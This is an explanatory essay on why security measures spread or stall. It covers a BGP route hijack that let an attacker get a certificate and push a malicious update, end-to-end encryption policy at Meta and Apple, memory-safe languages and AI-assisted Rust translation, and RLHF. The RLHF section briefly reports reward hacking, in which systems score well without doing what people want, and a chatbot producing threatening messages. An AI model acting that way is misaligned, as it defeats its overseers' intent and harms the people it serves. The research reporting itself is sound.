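1. A false announcement for 256 of Hetzner's addresses appeared, apparently from a network called NexonHost. It listed Hetzner as the source of the route, so it matched the registry.
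2. Hetzner normally announced these addresses as part of a much larger block. Routers prefer the more specific route, so traffic for Softaculous went to the attacker.
3. The attacker requested a certificate for Softaculous's domains from Let's Encrypt, which tests control of a domain from several places on the internet. The false route had spread so widely that the tests reached the attacker's server.
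4. With a valid certificate, the attacker delivered a malicious software update to a small number of customers.

Hetzner's record allowed announcements for address blocks as small as this one. Madory thinks a stricter record would have limited the false route's spread enough for Let's Encrypt to refuse the certificate. If every network had used BGPsec, it would have exposed the forgery, because Hetzner never signed that path.

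Operators are instead starting to adopt another partial measure, ASPA, in which a network publishes a list of the providers that carry its traffic. Had Hetzner published such a list, networks that checked it could have seen that NexonHost was not on it. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 556 networks with ASPA records at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier, but that is only about 0.5 percent of all networks. However, Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis of routing leaks, in which a network passes on routes it should have kept to itself. The analysis suggests that adoption by well-placed networks could reduce the number of networks affected by these leaks by up to 96 percent.

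## End-to-end encryption as a default or an option

HTTPS protects a message only until it reaches the messaging company's server, where the company can read it. Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read it. This protects users from anyone who might get their messages from the company, such as hackers, dishonest employees and governments. Police and child-safety organisations argue that it puts children at greater risk, because the company can no longer detect abuse. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage apply end-to-end encryption automatically for well over a billion people, which shows that the technology works. Other companies have made it optional, or have offered it and then removed it.

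### The settlement of the 1990s

Encrypted messaging relies on public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in 1976. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which they keep secret and use to decrypt those messages.

In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to export products that contained it. Browser makers shipped a weaker version abroad, with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker has to try. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in about eight days.

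In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave the government a way in:

1. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, in a form that only the government could unlock.
3. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves of the chip's key and use them to recover the key for the call.

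The following year, the researcher Matt Blaze found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block against forgery. It had just 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed and then make calls that the government could not unlock. Privacy campaigners opposed the chip, and so did technology companies that wanted foreign customers. Later plans for storing keys also failed, and in 1999 the government dropped nearly all the export controls.

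Campaigners usually count this as a victory for privacy. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024), the president of the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that it mostly protected commerce. She notes that the same administration had published a framework for online commerce in 1997 that endorsed advertising as a source of income and set no limits on the data companies could collect. Once encryption was legal, companies decided where to use it. They quickly adopted SSL, the forerunner of the encryption in HTTPS, to protect card payments, but the large email providers did not include PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for end-to-end encrypted email, in their standard service.

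Whittaker suggests that police and intelligence agencies could accept losing control of encryption because companies would be collecting the data anyway and could hand it over. She says she has "no hard proof" of this, but she cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden about BULLRUN, a programme the National Security Agency began in 2000 to get data through technology companies and, where that failed, to undermine their encryption. The programme shows what the agency did after the controls ended, but not why the government ended them. It is also partly evidence against her suggestion, since an agency content to lose control of encryption would have had less reason to weaken it in secret.

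### Was PGP simply too hard to use?

Phil Zimmermann released PGP in 1991, six years before the commerce framework, but few people used it. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email with PGP. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. Scott Ruoti and colleagues ran a similar test in 2015 with a newer PGP tool that worked inside webmail. Nine of their ten pairs of volunteers failed to exchange an encrypted message within an hour.

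Volunteers struggled most with keys. To send a message with PGP, a person had to create a pair of keys, get the recipient's public key and understand which key to use for what. The recipient also needed PGP. A shopper using SSL did none of this, because the browser maker and the shop had already done the work.

WhatsApp later showed that a company could remove this burden. Its app creates the keys and fetches those of the user's contacts automatically, so in 2016 about a billion people got end-to-end encryption by updating an app. But WhatsApp writes the software at both ends of every conversation, while rival email providers would have had to agree on a common format and a way to look up keys. They also could no longer have filtered spam by its content, and Google would have lost the text it used until 2017 to choose advertisements in Gmail. The usability studies explain why people did not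 adopt PGP on their own, but Whittaker's argument better explains why email companies did so little to make it easier.

### What a company gives up

The operator of an end-to-end encrypted service can still see who writes to whom and when, but cannot read the messages. This rules out several things that companies routinely do on their servers.

With end-to-end encryption, the messaging company cannot compare photos with databases of known child abuse images or look for signs of fraud or grooming in the text. It can still act when a recipient reports a message, because the recipient's phone can send the company a readable copy. Search has to run on the user's device, using the messages stored there.

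Account recovery also gets harder. People who turn on Advanced Data Protection, Apple's end-to-end encryption option for iCloud storage, must first set up a recovery key or name a contact who can help them, because Apple will no longer have the keys it would need to restore their data. The option does not cover some sharing features, such as shared photo albums and joint editing of documents in Apple's office apps, which Apple still offers without end-to-end encryption. The company also loses access to text that it could have used for other products, such as advertising or AI assistants.

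| Service | End-to-end encryption | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Default since 2016 | Fees from businesses, and advertisements outside private chats |
| Telegram | Optional, for chats between two people | Subscriptions, and advertisements in public channels |
| Facebook Messenger | Optional from 2016, default from December 2023 | Advertisements on Facebook |
| Instagram | Optional in some regions from December 2023, removed on May 8, 2026 | Advertisements on Instagram |

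When WhatsApp turned on encryption for everyone, it carried no advertisements and had just stopped charging users a dollar a year, so it had no income to lose by being unable to read messages. Facebook, now Meta, bought WhatsApp in 2014 and has since found ways to earn money from it that don't require reading private chats.

Telegram does not depend on reading private chats either, yet it stores ordinary ones on its servers in a form it can decrypt. This lets people open and search their whole history on any device. Anyone who wants end-to-end encryption must start a separate "secret chat", which stays on the two devices where it began. Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, defended this choice in 2017 by pointing out that many WhatsApp users backed up their messages to Apple's or Google's cloud storage without end-to-end encryption. His criticism was fair, and WhatsApp added end-to-end encrypted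 backups in 2021, but only as an option. Convenience seems to explain Telegram's design better than advertising does.

Messenger's switch to default encryption is harder to explain by revenue. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, yet it made the switch after seven years of offering encryption as an option. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), an alliance of groups that campaign for encryption, notes that the change was expensive and that governments pressed Meta not to make it. Meta has said that it does not use the text of people's private messages to choose advertisements. If so, encryption cost it little advertising income at the time. AI assistants may be changing that. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed in December 2025 that it may use people's interactions with its AI tools in private conversations to target advertising.

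### Why did Instagram drop encryption?

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that communication would "increasingly shift to private, encrypted services". Meta later promised to make end-to-end encryption the default for Instagram's direct messages but never did. In March 2026 it announced that it would remove even the option. A spokesperson said "very few people were opting in", and Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* reports that the company told those who wanted encryption to use WhatsApp.

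Meta gave no figure, but the statement is easy to believe because users had to find the setting and turn it on separately for every chat, and in many places they couldn't do so at all. *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (Wicho, 2026) includes a screenshot of a Spanish account's settings in which the option does not appear.

Research on retirement saving suggests how much defaults matter. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they declined. Participation among recent hires rose from 49 to 86 percent, even though joining had previously required only signing up. Saving for retirement is a bigger decision than choosing a chat setting, but the employees had to sign up only once, while Instagram's users had to turn on encryption separately for each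 conversation. Web users likewise left their cookie settings alone while telling pollsters that they worried about privacy.

Few people would have used Instagram's encryption option whether or not they valued encryption, so its low use is almost useless as evidence about demand. WhatsApp's figures are no better, because its users cannot turn encryption off. Asking every Instagram user once, with both choices equally prominent, would have come closer to measuring what people wanted.

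Low use can still be a real reason to drop an option. Meta had to maintain encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same service and rebuild features such as media sharing for the encrypted one. The Global Encryption Coalition, which opposed the removal, accepts that these were "real constraints". That effort was hard to justify for a small number of users. This explains why Meta did not keep the option as it was, but not why it gave up on making encryption the default, which would have immediately solved the problem of low use.

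Meta was also on trial when it made the announcement. New Mexico's attorney general had sued it for misleading people about the safety of its services and was using its encryption plans as evidence. Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*, conclude that encrypted messages on Instagram offered Meta "limited product upside and major courtroom downside". They are lawyers inferring a motive from the timing, and one of them used to advise the FBI director, but the inference is plausible.

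Sifaoui suggests another motive. Eleven days after the removal, platforms had to start complying with the Take It Down Act, an American law that gives them 48 hours to take down intimate images posted without consent. Sifaoui thinks this effectively requires scanning, which end-to-end encryption prevents. But the 48 hours start only when someone makes a valid request, and Meta kept encryption on Messenger, so the law is a weaker explanation than the trial.

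### The case against encryption by default

When platforms become aware of apparent child sexual exploitation, American law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. According to NCMEC, these reports are sometimes the only way for police to find a child or identify an abuser. A company that cannot read messages finds much less to report. The FBI adds that even a warrant does not help if the company has nothing readable to hand over.

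Meta's own staff expected this. A February 2019 analysis, included in documents from the New Mexico case, estimated that if Messenger had been encrypted the year before, Meta's reports of child sexual abuse images would have fallen by 65 percent, from 18.4 million to 6.4 million (Fine Day Radio, *Meta executives called Messenger encryption plan irresponsible in internal messages*). The next month, Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, called the encryption plan "so irresponsible" in a chat (Reuters, *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*, 2026). In 2023 other employees warned that 7.5 million reports a year from Messenger could disappear (IBTimes UK, *Unsealed Court Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse*).

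The prediction was close. NCMEC's chief legal officer told Congress that platforms had reported seven million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, and attributed the drop mainly to Messenger's new default encryption. The drop is good evidence that encryption hid a great deal of abuse from Meta, but poor evidence of how many more children were harmed, because one image can produce many reports and many reports never lead police to anyone.

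Other companies have acted on the same concern. About two weeks before Meta's announcement, TikTok said it would not encrypt direct messages end to end because it wanted to detect harm. Discord's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that the company could not meet its safety obligations if it fully encrypted teenagers' messages.

An unencrypted service exposes people to other dangers. Whittaker describes Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after helping her daughter obtain an abortion. Meta had given police their Messenger conversations, which became key evidence. *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety*, written for people who support victims of domestic violence, acknowledges that platforms may now detect more exploitation, but warns that victims often seek help through Instagram messages, which someone could use against them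 in court.

The danger to children also depends on how strangers find them. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a finding in an internal 2019 Meta document that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. Meta could stop making such recommendations without reading anyone's messages. That would protect some children, though not those whose abusers already know them.

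The court drew a similar distinction between services. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to keep end-to-end encryption off Instagram for five years. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, the judge left WhatsApp's encryption alone because WhatsApp does not recommend content or people. Facebook also kept its encryption, because few teenagers in New Mexico use Facebook. The state had asked for a ban on encryption for everyone under 18, and the judge declined partly because Meta had already removed it from Instagram, a decision Meta could have reversed at any time before the order.

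In July 2026, a Nevada court found that Meta had probably misled people about the safety of Messenger's encryption, and granted part of the order the state wanted (Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026)). The writer Mike Masnick, whom Schneier quotes in *New Mexico’s Meta Ruling and Encryption*, objects to courts treating encryption as a harmful design choice. If adding encryption can count against a company at trial, a cautious company will leave it out, even where it would protect far more people than it endangers.

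### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

At the end of 2022, Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, which extends end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data, including photos, notes and phone backups. Without it, Apple holds the keys to this data and can give police access. That access can extend to stored iMessages, because an ordinary iCloud backup can contain the key to them.

In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to be able to help with investigations. According to press reports, the government wanted access to encrypted backups, including those of Americans. Apple could have built a way in, but it has long promised never to do so. Instead, in February 2025, it stopped offering new users in Britain the option of extending end-to-end encryption to more of their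 data. Apple lists ten kinds of data that these users cannot encrypt this way. Fifteen others, such as saved passwords and health records, are still encrypted end to end by default, as are iMessage and FaceTime.

Apple could not switch the protection off for existing users in Britain because the keys were on the users' own devices. It said they would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, and that it would give them time to do so. On November 19, 2026, the news site MacRumors reported that Apple had still not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

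The American government objected to the first notice. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* says Britain dropped it after months of negotiation, then issued another that covered only Apple's British customers. Apple also challenged that one, so new users in Britain still can't turn on the option, though users elsewhere can.

People lost optional end-to-end encryption on Instagram and iCloud, while the default encryption on WhatsApp and iMessage survived. Sifaoui argues that optional protection is easier to remove because few people notice when it goes. This fits Instagram well but Apple less well, because the British government acted to preserve access it already had to most people's backups, and Apple never wanted to withdraw the option. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government has made similar demands about default encryption,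 since it normally refuses to confirm that any such demand exists.

The British government refused to confirm that it had served Apple with a notice until November 19, 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026) explains that the judges found confirmation would not damage national security because officials had already briefed the press about the notice. In a statement to Martin (2026) for *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the government compared its powers to a judge's authority to let police search a criminal's home, and said the notice only required Apple to maintain help it had given for years. For an account with Advanced Data Protection, however, Apple could do that only by regaining the keys. The tribunal has not ruled on whether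 the notice is lawful and expects to hear that case in the first half of 2027.

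## Memory-safe programming languages

End-to-end encryption does not protect a message from someone who has taken over the phone that decrypts it. Attackers often take over phones and computers by exploiting memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most of these errors. These languages have existed for decades, but the makers of operating systems and browsers kept writing in C and C++, which allow such errors. That has begun to change, most clearly at Google.

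Memory-safe languages protect a program's users from attacks that exploit memory errors, but not from attacks that exploit other mistakes, such as forgetting to check a password, which a programmer can make in any language.

### How a memory error happens

A program stores the items in a list next to each other in memory. Suppose a shop's program, written in C, holds a list of five prices, with a customer's password stored right after it. To find a price, the program starts at the address of the first one and counts forward. If someone asks for the seventh price, the program returns part of the password. C doesn't stop this, because it usually passes a list around as the address of its first item, without the length. Writing past the end can be worse, since an attacker may be able to change data that controls what the program does next.

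Another common mistake is using memory after freeing it. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a case in the Edge browser. The browser saved the address of some data, ran code from a web page that could free that memory, and then used the saved address.

Java, C# and Python prevent both mistakes. They check each position against the length of the list, and a garbage collector frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. This takes extra time and memory, which many programs can spare but operating system kernels and networking software often can't.

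Rust, a language that began at Mozilla, enforces most of its memory safety before the program runs. Each piece of memory has one owner, and Rust automatically frees the memory when its owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the memory, but the compiler, which turns the programmer's text into machine instructions, rejects any code that might use it after it has been freed. Rust still checks that list positions are valid while the program runs, but it needs no garbage collector.

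The guarantee doesn't cover all Rust code. Controlling hardware or calling a C library requires operations that the compiler can't verify, and programmers mark these with the word "unsafe". Nearly all memory errors in Rust involve such code, according to *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026). But *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found memory errors in Rust's standard libraries, and that code not marked "unsafe" could trigger some of them.

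### Seventy percent of serious flaws

*A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that about 70 percent of the security flaws Microsoft fixed and catalogued each year were memory errors, a proportion that had barely changed in more than a decade. Google found the same proportion among 912 serious flaws in Chrome since 2015, and half of those memory errors involved memory the program had already freed (Chromium's *Memory safety*). Google (2024) estimated that memory errors made up 75 percent of the catalogued flaws used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the software's maker has a fix.

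Both companies have a lot of C and C++ code, so these figures don't describe all software. But they are hard to blame on lack of effort. Microsoft had given its programmers training, code reviews and tools that search for errors. Chrome ran risky code in isolated processes, so that an attacker who took over one could not easily reach the rest of the computer. But every process uses memory, and on Android phones extra processes cause the system to close other apps and browser tabs. The Chromium project said it was reaching the limits of this approach.

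### Worse is better

The classic explanation of C's success is Richard Gabriel's essay *The Rise of Worse is Better*, from around 1990. Gabriel had helped design Common Lisp, a garbage-collected language that lost to C. In the essay, he contrasts two schools of design. Engineers at MIT and Stanford wanted a system to be correct and simple to use, even if that made it hard to build. The creators of Unix and C cared most about making it simple to build.

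Gabriel's example is an interruption that arrives while the operating system is doing a long job for a program. The MIT solution was to back out, save the program's place and restart the job automatically. Unix stayed simple by sometimes just returning an error code, which left every programmer to write code that checked for it and tried again. C similarly leaves programmers to keep track of the lengths of arrays.

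Simple software was easy to move to new machines and ran well on small, slow ones. C therefore spread quickly, and its popularity attracted people who wanted to improve it, an example of increasing returns. Gabriel says that Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers by 1987, but that many more experts wanted to work on C compilers.

The essay relies on anecdotes, and Gabriel admits to caricaturing the New Jersey school. He predicts that a simple system, once popular, will improve until it is almost right. C++ did gain a safer kind of list that checks its bounds, but programmers had to choose to use it, and Microsoft found its use hard to enforce.

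By 2019 C++ was also a mature language that was fast and predictable, used little memory and ran on almost any machine. Companies had large amounts of working C and C++ code and programmers who knew how to maintain it, and connecting a new language to that code cost money too. Safe languages had won much of the rest of the market. Many Microsoft teams, for example, wrote new features for customers in C#.

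Software makers also faced little legal liability. Their licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage caused by flaws, and American courts have rarely applied product liability law to software. A company that loses data to an attacker therefore bears most of the cost, though it had little way to tell before buying how many memory errors the software contained. The maker still pays to find and fix flaws, so it has some reason to prevent them, but less than if it also paid for the damage.

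The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that makes software companies liable for certain harms from defective products, even if they weren't negligent. It is due to cover products sold after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim, so a hacked business could not.

### Android's new code

Google showed that a company could reduce memory errors without replacing its old code. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors made up more than 70 percent of Android's vulnerabilities each year from 2019 to 2021, but under 20 percent in 2025. If the number of other vulnerabilities had stayed constant, a drop from 70 to 20 percent would mean about 90 percent fewer memory errors.

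Google's strategy was to write new code in safe languages and leave most of the old code in place. To see why this can work, suppose an operating system contains 900 memory errors, and engineers find and fix a third of those remaining each year. The total stays at 900 if new code adds 300 errors a year, but falls to about 79 after six years if new code adds none.

Google's programmers added far more C++ than Rust to Android up to 2022, and Rust moved slightly ahead only in 2025. Rust therefore can't explain all of the early improvement in memory safety. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, probably contributed.

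Android had about five million lines of Rust in 2025, and Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is very little to base a rate on, and attackers and researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code. But even if the true rate for Rust were 20 times higher, it would be 1/250 of the rate for C and C++.

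Rust also seemed to save Google work. Reviewers spent about 25 percent less time on Rust changes, which needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. Programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

Google tried to make the comparison fair by using only changes made by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, but it did not assign the languages at random. Programmers may use Rust more for new, self-contained parts and C++ for altering old code that much else depends on, which would make C++ look worse. The figures also leave out the time developers spent learning Rust and initially writing the code. Google had spent years promoting Rust, and it published ratios without the underlying rates. The results are good evidence that Rust did not slow Android's developers down much, but weaker evidence that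 it made them faster.

### Government advice and its limits

In December 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners urged software makers to publish plans for moving to memory-safe languages (CISA, 2023). Later guidance from CISA and the FBI set a date of January 1, 2026. For existing products, the agencies asked only for a plan by then and a reasonable effort to follow it, although TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* makes the date sound like a deadline for abandoning C and C++.

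CISA and the National Security Agency repeated this nonbinding advice in June 2025, calling memory-safe languages the most comprehensive protection against memory errors (CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities*, 2025). They also accepted that old systems and outside libraries sometimes make unsafe languages necessary in practice (ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*).

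The government had more power as a customer. From 2022, White House rules required federal agencies to have software suppliers state that they followed secure development practices. These practices were general and did not include a ban on C. On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it "unproven and burdensome" (Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Individual agencies can still set their own conditions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

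Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord led CISA's campaign for safer software and helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge, but they have since left the agency. In November 2026 they started their own organisation to continue the work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

### Translating old code with AI

Writing only new code in a memory-safe language leaves the memory errors in old code in place until someone finds them. Translating the old code would remove many of them at once, but this used to cost too much for most projects. AI coding tools sharply lowered that cost in 2026.

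*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes translating part of the Ladybird browser from C++ to Rust. Both versions had to produce identical output, and more than 65,000 tests showed no regressions.

A much larger translation moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on the translation at a time, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

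GitHub translated the program that runs its Copilot coding agents into Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

| Project | Old language | Lines of code | Time with AI | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird (part) | C++ | 25,000 | 2 weeks | Several months for one programmer |
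| Bun | Zig | 535,496 | 11 days | About a year for three engineers |
| GitHub Copilot runtime | TypeScript | Over 800,000 | About 14.5 weeks | None given |

The estimates in the last column come from people who did the work and were pleased with it, but the gaps are too large for optimism alone to explain. The GitHub project shows only that translating code now takes less work, because TypeScript was already memory-safe. The project took 128 separate sets of changes, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

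Bun shows the effects of a translation most clearly. The new version fixed 128 bugs, including crashes and memory leaks, and ran 2 to 5 percent faster in most tests. The translation also introduced 19 known faults, which have since been fixed. About 4 percent of the new code is marked unsafe, partly because Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries.

Bun and Ladybird both had thorough tests that didn't depend on the old language, so a mistranslation was likely to show up quickly. Many old C programs have no such tests. When Google's security team used AI to translate giflib, a C library for reading images, into Rust, it dealt with this problem by feeding the old and new versions the same generated inputs and comparing the results. The Rust version ran as fast as the original, but the AI's work still needed human oversight (InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using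 AI and Differential Fuzzing*, 2026).

Automatic translators also often produce Rust that is unsafe throughout, which has no safety benefit. *ENCRUST* (Sim, 2026) tested a fix on 15 C programs totaling 197,706 lines. The system gives each function a safe core inside a wrapper that the rest of the program can call like the old function, and an AI agent then works on the remaining unsafe parts. All 15 programs had substantially less unsafe code afterward and still passed their tests.

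### Why Google changed languages

Memory errors had fallen below 70 percent of Android's vulnerabilities by 2022, before CISA asked for plans and well before AI could translate large programs, so neither explains that improvement. American software makers were also no more liable for flaws than before. Phone buyers can't see which language Android's programmers use, and there is no sign that buyers asked for Rust.

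Better technology mattered more. Garbage-collected languages had never suited the lowest levels of an operating system, so before Rust, Google would have had to give up speed or control to make that code memory-safe. Rust removed most of that trade-off.

Google could also adopt Rust gradually and without anyone else's agreement. A team that rewrites one component makes it safer immediately, even if every other team stays with C++. SSH spread for the same reason, while DNSSEC needed both domain owners and internet providers to act. Because Google maintains Android, Google itself saves money when its programmers make fewer mistakes.

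Smaller projects face the same choice with less money. Ladybird's developers rejected Rust in 2024 because it didn't suit the structure of a browser well, then changed their minds after another year without finding a better alternative. Even with AI to help, they plan to keep developing the browser mainly in C++ and move parts of it to Rust over a long period.

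## Training on human feedback and watermarking text

Rust made Android safer and also seemed to save Google work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment technique that began as safety research, similarly had both safety and commercial benefits, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built its products around it. OpenAI also developed a hidden watermark that could show whether ChatGPT had written a text. The watermark had no benefit for ChatGPT's users and could reveal that some of them had used it, and OpenAI held it back.

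RLHF makes a chatbot safer mainly for the people who use it, by reducing invented facts and offensive answers. A watermark would protect people who read the text later, such as teachers marking essays, from being misled about who wrote it.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn the highest score, or reward, it can. Someone has to define the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. If the reward were a simple formula based on the robot's sensors, the robot would often learn to score well without doing what people wanted. The researchers, most of them from OpenAI and DeepMind, link this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours.

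Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂).

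When two options have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will choose either one. If one option scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the robot practises to earn high scores from the reward model, so people have to judge less than 1 percent of what it does.

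Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and most tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula. People had to keep comparing new clips throughout training, because otherwise the robot could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it sometimes continued a request instead of answering it. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more writing assignments.

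Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. A reward model learned from these comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer.
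3. The language model practised on 31,000 customer requests, and training made answers with high predicted scores more likely.

In the third step, the model could learn to produce strange answers that the reward model happened to overrate. To discourage this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first step. Training then maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)],

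where *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to request *x*, π is the probability that the new model gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that the first-step model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely, the penalty is 4.6β.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to follow. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

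InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as much without that instruction, and far more when told to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3. During training, OpenAI had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so the model mostly learned to do what people asked.

InstructGPT also had an alignment tax. It did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They reduced the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step, so that the model also kept training on its original task. This improved results on every test, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on one of them, but it was still worse at reading comprehension and translation. Raters liked its answers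 about as much as before. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computation that GPT-3 had needed.

### Why RLHF spread

In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for developers using its language models. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

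AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that the leading companies use RLHF because they need it to compete, and not necessarily because they care deeply about alignment. AE Studio does alignment research and wants governments and companies to fund more of it, so it has an interest in claiming that alignment is profitable. But Dai, a critic of the companies, makes a similar point in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, calling RLHF "almost exactly tailored to build better products" and comparing it to a focus group. Dai objects that RLHF produces a chatbot that sounds good, which is a different problem from preventing a catastrophe.

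Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, thinks RLHF mattered less to sales than this suggests. In the discussion of his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced threatening messages in early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. That example depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

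The history of OpenAI's models gives Christiano some support. OpenAI gave developers InstructGPT models in January 2022. It had trained them on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a slightly different method. A later model, davinci-002, learned by imitating answers that people had written or rated highly, without a reward model. OpenAI used full RLHF for its successor, davinci-003, in November 2022.

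Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares davinci-003 with davinci-002 on several tasks, including classifying 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, davinci-003 was slightly worse, at 87.2 percent correct against 91.6 percent. With no examples, its accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than davinci-002's. It also wrote better rhymes, but its summaries were about 65 percent longer. Scale supplied OpenAI with human feedback and had an interest in a good result, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Even so, the gain was largest for plain requests without examples, which are what most people type into a chatbot.

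Commercial appeal therefore better explains why RLHF became standard than why it was developed. Researchers concerned about safety had developed it on games and simulated robots years before it improved a product. By the time OpenAI had to decide whether to use it, the technique was cheap, customers liked the results, and most of the lost performance had been recovered.

### What user approval selects

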